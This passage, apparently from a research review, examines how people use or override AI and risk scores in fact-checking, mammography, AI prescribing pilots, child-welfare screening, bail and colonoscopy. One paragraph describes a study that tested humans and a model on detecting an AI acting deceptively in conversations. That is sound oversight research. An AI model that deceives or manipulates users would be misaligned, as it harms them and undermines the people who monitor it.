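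They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. Search results with quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences to 73.3%, a significant improvement over no help. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did not make them less accurate.

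Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better than unaided raters. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, which made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

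This fits Fok and Weld's view that help is useful when it lets people check the answer. A quotation from a web page can help readers even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, whereas the AI's reasoning leads them towards the same mistake.

The divided system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. The evidence may not account for the whole two-point gain over the earlier 89.3%, because these raters worked in a later round and some could have practised in earlier ones. Practice evidently mattered, since unaided raters' individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% by the last round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than giving them no help. An agency that gives its staff such help would therefore need to test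 it again as they gain experience.

### When confidence does not find the right cases

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) applied deferral to a wider mix of questions, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of online participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which is far too few to rule out chance.

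A larger gain was possible. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that gave people exactly those questions would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence couldn't be used to identify them because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The questions on which the AI was least confident were also hard for people. On 122 of them, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Passing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy, as in the invented example where staff were worse at hard cases than the agency believed. The study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, met both conditions that deferral needs. The AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard sentences.

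The researchers tried two kinds of help on these hard questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. The gain came mostly from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions. They tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right.

In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller tasks and asked people to do the ones it was least sure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the reading passages but fell by 42 points on the science questions. It did not change on the deception questions, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the problem. If the conversation was about gardening, people got tasks about gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. There were only about 15 questions of each type on average, so the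 sizes of these changes are very uncertain.

Dividing cases by type might work better than dividing them by confidence. In one set of deception questions, people were good at noticing social manipulation and the AI at noticing technical threats, but the researchers have not yet tested a rule that divides cases this way.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

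In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. This division was more cautious than full deferral because a person still read every scan.

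*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. With two readings for each of the others, every 100 scans needed about 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings instead of 200. That is a reduction of 45%, close to the measured 44%.

The table combines the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

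| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are an important check on the detection rate because screening can find slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. A method that finds more of the dangerous cancers should leave fewer to appear later.

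The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that halving the readings for most women did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), but did not test these differences statistically.

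The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped the women, or some of the tumours may have been harmless. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence.

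MASAI also tested two changes at once. Sending most scans to one radiologist presumably saved the time, and marking suspicious areas may have helped find the extra cancers. But no group of women had only one of the changes, so the trial can't separate their effects. A hospital that sent most scans to one radiologist without marking suspicious areas might not get the same results.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding more cancers with AI, about one more per 1,000 women in each country, though neither programme assigned women at random.

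### What 100 or 500 cases without an error can rule out

Utah has gone further than MASAI and is withdrawing doctors' review in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, based on facial photographs and a questionnaire. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the pilot run for 12 months and specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology. The AI defers to doctors by type of case. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that it handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

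ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

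Suppose that doctors review n cases and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is r and errors occur independently, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Error rates that would make it less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The limit is therefore the rate at which (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, or

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Cases with no errors | Rules out error rates above | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
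|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero | 5% |

After 100 cases without an error, the AI's error rate could still be nearly 3%. After 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable if the worst likely mistake is prescribing a cream that doesn't work. But an AI that would seriously harm about 100 in every 100,000 patients has a 61% chance of harming none of the first 500.

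Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has larger review stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the doctors found no errors, these samples would rule out error rates above 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

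Nolla's AI can move on with up to five disagreements in its first 100 cases, because the threshold is 95% agreement. With five, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. But a disagreement is not always an error by the AI. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second doctor had reviewed them. About two-thirds of the apparent errors therefore disappeared after the second review.

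Doctors may also agree with the AI because they missed its errors. Utah could measure this by asking doctors to write their own prescriptions for some patients before they see the AI's.

The formula also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the company doesn't change the model. The error rate in a small group can be much higher than the overall rate. For example, if only 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above 5.8% for patients with dark skin.

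Once doctors review only a 10% sample, they will miss most individual errors. If the AI makes ten errors in a month, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample contains none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the rest, but it will miss a patient who gets the wrong cream, sees no improvement and stops using the app.

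## Official records: what happens when people override a score

An agency that uses a risk score usually records what its staff saw and what they decided, so researchers can study thousands of overrides by people doing their normal jobs. But the information staff saw was not assigned at random, so each study depends on an accident or policy change that makes a fair comparison possible.

### When Allegheny's staff can override the score

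Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it, so screeners in Allegheny County have a choice only about the other reports, most of which allege neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool affects only these other reports.

Most research covers the tool's first version, which the county used from August 2016 to November 2018. It gave every child two scores, one for the chance of another report and one for the chance of foster care, and staff saw only the highest score in the household.

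A screener gathered the facts, made a recommendation, ran the tool and passed the report to a supervisor, who made the final decision. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still close the report but had to document the reason. The investigators who visited families never saw the score. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners did not learn how their cases turned out, so they had little chance to learn which of their overrides were right.

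Even the number of overrides is uncertain. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21% of the children labelled mandatory. The county's own evaluation implies 39%, and other studies fall in between. The studies cover overlapping years of the same policy, but some count children, others count reports, and they exclude different cases. Cheng and colleagues also used scores recalculated later, so some of their "mandatory" cases were never shown with that label on screen. An agency that publishes a single override rate should therefore state what it counted.

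### A software fault that showed wrong scores

The recalculation was needed because the tool had a fault. For more than a year, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so part of a family's history could appear not to exist. Most of the scores on screen were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed the score when it was wrong, an experiment no agency could ethically run on purpose.

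The researchers studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and first checked that staff were paying attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, but it chose different ones. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Decisions changed most for the highest and lowest scores, which fits Wildeman's finding that caseworkers disregard scores in the middle.

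The researchers then compared the score on screen with the score the tool should have shown.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory on screen | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with 11–15 on screen | about 30% |

Staff investigated families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. If they had simply followed the screen, the last two rows would be the same. When a report should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

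Staff could have done this without noticing the fault. They had heard the allegation and could open the family's records, where the missing history was still visible. A screener who read about three earlier referrals would worry about the child whether the score was 12 or 18.

They were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families labelled mandatory by mistake, well above the average for all reports. Below the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same score. The study is therefore better evidence that people identify children the algorithm has missed than that they avoid investigating families it has wrongly flagged.

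The comparison also treats the corrected score as the standard, although it can be wrong about a family too. Some scores changed for reasons other than the fault, because the county's records change as a case develops, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, staff would appear to have recognized that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault.

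Investigators' findings give some independent support, because the investigators had not seen the scores. Among investigated families whose displayed scores were 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they could still look at the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff might not do as well. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. The researchers point out that an explanation could have helped or hurt. If the tool had listed "no earlier referrals" as a reason for a low score, a screener who knew the family might have spotted the fault. Another screener might have taken the list as a summary of the records and not opened them.

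### Outcomes that nobody sees

The investigators' findings cover only the families they visited. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem: the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

Suppose that 100 reports have the same high score. Screeners investigate 60, and investigators find a child in serious danger in 24 of them. Nobody visits the other 40 families. The share of all 100 children who are in danger is then

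24/100 + u/100,

where u is the unknown number among the 40, so the answer could be anything from 24% to 64%. It would be wrong to assume that 40% of the unvisited children are in danger because 40% of the visited ones were. Screeners closed those reports for reasons, such as a caller's tone, that may not be in the records. If their reasons were good, u is close to zero and the overrides were excellent. If their reasons were bad, the overrides left many children in danger.

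Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between people and algorithms. An override that leads to an investigation can be checked against what the investigation finds, but an override that closes a report usually goes unchecked. In bail cases, outcomes are missing for the people the judge detains.

De-Arteaga and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing decisions with scores rather than with outcomes. Cheng and colleagues needed outcomes to estimate how accurate the score would have been alone. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and they used each child's actual outcome even where the score would have led to the opposite decision. As they acknowledge, closing a report probably makes foster care less likely and another report more likely, so the outcome depends in part on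 the decision they were trying to judge.

### Who deserves credit for the smaller racial gap

Cheng and colleagues focused mainly on race, comparing the county's actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child scoring 15 or more. They found that the rule would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the gap was nine points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

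The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors, including an identifier that sometimes referred to more than one child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
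| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held, but the accuracy result reversed. In the first analysis, the score alone was more accurate than staff with the tool (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the second it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. Nobody should base a decision about automation on a ranking that can reverse when analysts clean the data differently.

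The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 for the hypothetical rule partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. In the corrected data, however, the rule would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with the 47% whom staff selected. Investigating more families could explain part of the rule's larger racial gap, but the relative difference is larger too. Under the rule, a Black child would have been 36% more likely than a white child to face an investigation, compared with 16% under staff using the tool. In the original data, the gap was smaller under staff than under the rule at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

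GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits the workers with reducing these disparities, whether or not they meant to. In interviews, workers said they adjusted for the score's heavy reliance on a family's past contact with public services.

Rittenhouse and colleagues give credit to the tool. They object that nobody designed the score to work alone, so a comparison with the score alone is purely theoretical. Their own comparison is between staff with the tool and staff before it. They examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and measured how the gap between reports involving Black children and those involving only white children changed when the tool arrived:

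change due to the tool = (Black − white, after) − (Black − white, before).

The gap had been 10.9 points and fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, it fell by 6.0 points, about 65% of the earlier gap. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. To test whether other changes in the county explained the removal result, the researchers checked it against the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, which the score could not affect.

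This method assumes that the two groups' investigation rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Screening decisions had no such control group, because the county investigates all abuse reports. The overall screening gap also fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then partly returned. The reduction lasted only among the highest scores, which suggests that the mandatory label and the need for a supervisor's approval produced most of the effect, rather than the displayed score.

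A racial gap in investigations can shrink because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a little of both overall. But among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the county investigated more children of both groups after adopting the tool, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. So the gap probably narrowed partly because staff investigated white children they would previously have overlooked.

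Rittenhouse and colleagues also faced selective labels when they tried to test whether children were better off. They counted a closed report as a mistake if a child from the household entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, by 18% for each group. These are useful signs, but a closed report can lead to foster care only if the family comes to the agency's attention again, so the researchers counted a closed report as correct even if a child was suffering and nobody reported it.

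Two of the three researchers have a stake in the results. Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed in a 2024 version of the paper that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had built the tool under contract to the county and still worked with it. The estimated reduction in the screening gap among the highest scores also fell from 83% in a 2023 version, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, to 65% in the published version, and the estimated reduction in the removal gap fell from 73% to 48%.

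The two teams' findings can both be true, since one compares staff and tool together with the tool alone, and the other compares the pair with staff alone. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap was 7.8 points without the tool and 7.1 with it, so the tool's overall effect looks small over the period they studied. The gap for the score alone was far larger, which would be the concern if the county were considering full automation. For a county deciding whether to give its staff a score, the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues is more relevant. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills found results in the same direction, though it included very few Black children.

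### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

Courts have used risk scores for longer than child-protection agencies, and judges often override them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a score so that judges could keep low-risk people out of prison. The score led judges to give shorter sentences to defendants with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

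Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to get high scores, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. If researchers judged these overrides only by whether the defendant reoffended, many would look like mistakes, even though the judges were weighing blame, which the score does not measure.

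Stevenson and Doleac compared whole groups of defendants before and after courts began using the score, so they did not have to guess what each defendant would have done under a different sentence. However, this comparison cannot show which individual overrides were right.

Virginia's judges received a score together with a recommendation based on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) separates the effects of the two using a change in Kentucky's bail system. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011. From that month they also received recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a fixed cut-off. A judge with a case just below the cut-off therefore had the same prediction as before, plus advice to be lenient.

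The advice increased lenient bail decisions in these borderline cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) likewise stresses in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed although the predictions did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge, because if someone commits a crime after release, the decision is easier to defend when it followed official advice. If so, people may follow an algorithm without believing that it knows more than they do, and no explanation of its reasoning would change that.

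Judges differed in how often they followed the advice, and this harmed Black defendants. Albright reports that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of Albright's paper, judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Discretion thus worked against Black defendants in Kentucky, while in Allegheny it kept the racial gap well below what the score alone would have produced. Having a person in the process therefore does not reliably make decisions either fairer or less fair.

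Albright measured judges' decisions, not what defendants did afterwards. This avoids the selective-labels problem but leaves open whether the extra leniency was a good thing.

Judges' behaviour around elections also suggests that they use recommendations to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the advice more often did little for public safety.

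### The one judge in ten who beats the algorithm

To find out whether overrides are right, researchers have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They can do this by comparing strict and lenient judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 120 break the rules. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 break the rules. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the additional 300 people include 150 rule-breakers. So about half of the similar 300 defendants whom the strict judge detained would have broken the rules if released, although the strict judge's records contain no outcomes for them. Outcomes are also unknown for the 100 defendants whom both judges would detain, and researchers must estimate them by extrapolating the trend across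 judges.

Researchers can then compare a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If only 90 of the 600 defendants with the lowest scores would have broken the rules, the strict judge, by overriding the scores, released 30 more rule-breakers than the algorithm would have.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed tools of this kind in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and applied them to bail decisions in one American city from October 2016 onwards. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

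The successful judges seem to have made more use of relevant private information, and they reacted less strongly to striking events that do little to predict risk. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, but it fits Meehl's broken-leg exception.

The differences between judges are also a reason not to generalise from the randomised bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, because its result may reflect one judge's habits.

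A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would need to check whether the judges who did better at first also did better on later cases, because over a few dozen cases some judges will look good by luck. Even then, the check would measure only how well judges prevent misconduct, and judges can have other legitimate aims, as Virginia's judges show.

### Polish endoscopists after the AI was switched off

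These overrides all depend on a person who can still judge a case unaided. The screeners De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to do so before the tool arrived. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland seemed to show, within months of an AI's introduction, the loss of skill that Bainbridge had warned of.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covers four centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on screen during the examination. Afterwards, the doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that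 can become cancer.

| | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 points in examinations without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely cause. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

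The last row is the best reason for doubt. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it also found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it beforehand. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the AI's help. A simpler explanation is that something else changed at the same time. For example, the centres may have begun to see healthier patients, which would lower detection with and without AI.

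The doctors were also busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one, and a hurried doctor may inspect the bowel less thoroughly. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot show whether detection was falling anyway.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to the AI's help may look less carefully on days without it, and could recover as soon as it was gone for good. Three months is a short time to forget a technique practised thousands of times. To distinguish lost skill from reduced care, researchers could withdraw the AI for several weeks and see how quickly detection recovers, or have a second doctor repeat some examinations to count what the first one missed.

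A missed adenoma matters to a patient examined while the system is down, whether the doctor has lost skill or concentration, but the remedies differ. Regular practice without the AI might preserve a skill, though these doctors already examined patients regularly without it and still found adenomas less often.

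## Observing and interviewing caseworkers

An agency's records may show that a supervisor rejected a score, but not whether the supervisor had private information, misunderstood the score or never looked at it. To find out, researchers have recorded caseworkers' meetings, watched them work and interviewed them.

### Transcripts of team meetings in Colorado

Wildeman and three co-authors used recordings of meetings to study how teams in Douglas County, Colorado, talked about risk scores. The recordings come from the trial with Fitzpatrick and Sadowski that lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. That trial randomly assigned which teams could see a score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 recordings survived, covering 207 reports of suspected maltreatment.

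Each team looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that discussion, then made a final decision. The process took about 12 minutes per report on average. Like the score that Grimon and Mills studied, the score ran from 1 to 20 and did not use the new report.

Caseworkers got little from scores in the middle of the range. One team that could not decide whether to investigate looked up the score and found an 8, which a caseworker said was "probably about how we're feeling". Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed, for each score, the predicted percentage of children the agency would remove. This might have given the middle scores some meaning, but the teams never discussed it.

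Very high and very low scores got more attention. If such a score matched what the team already thought, the team accepted it and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. If it didn't match, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score, arguing that it relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context.

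In one case of suspected neglect, the score was 19 but the team closed the report. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. In another case, a team thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. The new report was about a step-parent, whose household was apparently not included in the score.

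The objection about the step-parent resembles Meehl's broken-leg example, but other objections were guesses about how the model worked. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 prompted a caseworker to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already working with the same child.

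There was also no significant association between scores and decisions, but that result is imprecise. Given the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Transcripts also miss any influence that people don't mention, and caseworkers knew researchers would study the recordings.

Timing may also explain why the score had so little effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that their Colorado score helped by sparing workers from piecing together a family's history. In Douglas County, teams had done that work before they saw the score.

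### What Allegheny's screeners knew about their tool

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits to Allegheny County's hotline, where staff had used a score for about five years. The researchers watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, then interviewed them and two more supervisors.

Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county publishes details of the model on its website, but it told its staff little because it feared they would enter information in ways that produced the score they wanted. Staff therefore experimented by betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

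Many of the caseworkers' guesses about the score were right, for example that earlier referrals raise it. But they thought larger families always scored higher, when in fact having more children lowers the score. One supervisor believed that receiving public assistance raised it, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in 2018.

These mistakes matter because staff decided whether to trust a score partly by guessing what had produced it. A screener who wrongly attributes a high score to the number of children may dismiss a score that reflects real danger. Secrecy also did not fully prevent manipulation, since one participant avoided entering too many types of allegation if they might raise the score unfairly.

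Several screeners wanted the tool to show which factors had most influenced each score, and thought this would help them judge when to trust it. Experiments give little reason to expect such explanations to improve accuracy much. But most of those experiments lasted one session, so they could not test whether explanations would correct false beliefs that staff had formed over years.

Staff also had good reasons to override the tool. In one case, it had counted the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Screeners recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other and so raise the score.

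### Pressure to agree

Managers influenced how Allegheny's staff used the score, whatever the staff thought of it. The county's analysts held a monthly meeting about how often staff had overridden the mandatory label on the highest scores. Staff did not know whether there was a limit on overrides, but felt that in some months they had made too many. Some said they sometimes sent investigators to families against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

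Supervisors also felt pressure from the caseworkers who visited the families, who complained about unnecessary investigations. These caseworkers never saw the score, so a supervisor could not easily explain to them why a weak allegation had led to a visit.

Staff had to write down their reasons for overriding the label. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people reflect and to give the county feedback on possible errors. Staff found it tedious and often got no reply. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff gave up commenting. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had.

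Caseworkers did not always describe their own behaviour accurately. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a report to investigating it because the score was high, although it was below the level that made an investigation mandatory.

Interviews with thirteen people in one office can't show how common any of this is, and those people described the pressure they felt, not the county's actual policy. The interviews do show that an agreement rate can be misleading, because the county's records look the same whether a supervisor finds a score convincing or only wants to avoid paperwork and questions.

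### Polish job centres, where staff rarely changed the result

Staff in Polish job centres could also overrule their software, but they almost never did. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the lowest profile, which excluded them from most programmes. The software assigned profiles using the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor asked the other questions in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list.

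Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the computed profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. The two figures are compatible. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so if each person was profiled once, 0.58% is only one or two changes per counsellor.

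One likely reason is lack of time. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. A counsellor who changed a profile also had to type a justification, and even a three-minute note would have lengthened the average interview by more than half. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also reports that staff lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

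Counsellors had influence despite the low rate, because they decided how to phrase each question, whether to ask it and which answer to record. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but did not include homelessness. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" if employers were rejecting a client for having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the client was dirty. Counsellors could also make sure that a homeless person got the lowest profile whatever the automated result.

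These choices could change the result just as an override would, but they did not count as overrides. Clients could not see the options, so they could not correct a wrong answer. An agency that makes overrides difficult may therefore push staff to exercise their judgement where nobody can review it.

Written justifications alone can't explain the low override rate in Poland. Allegheny required them too, and its supervisors still rejected at least a fifth of mandatory labels. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Allegheny's covers only the highest scores and Poland's covers every case. Allegheny's staff had also heard the allegation, which the score largely left out. Polish counsellors had themselves supplied most of the answers used to build the profile, which may have given them less reason to disagree with it.

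### When to show the score, and to whom

An agency that adds a score to casework must decide when the score appears, whether staff judge the case before seeing it, and whether one person or a team sees it. It must also decide whether a high score triggers a default, what staff must write when they override it, and whether they later learn how cases turned out. Researchers have rarely varied one of these choices while keeping the rest of the system the same, so most of the evidence comes from agencies that differ in many other ways.

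Grimon and Mills found that risk scores helped when teams chose which families to investigate, and Baron and colleagues found that they helped when supervisors chose which cases needed closer scrutiny. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied scores used during investigations in 121 American counties and found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% among investigated children, mainly those at relatively low risk. This drop could mean fewer mistaken findings, fewer children harmed or more abuse missed.

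No study has tested the same score at two different steps. Until one does, it seems sensible to show a score at the step where its prediction matches the decision being made. Allegheny's screeners objected that they had to judge whether a child was safe now, while the score predicted removal within two years. That prediction is more relevant to deciding which families need long-term help.

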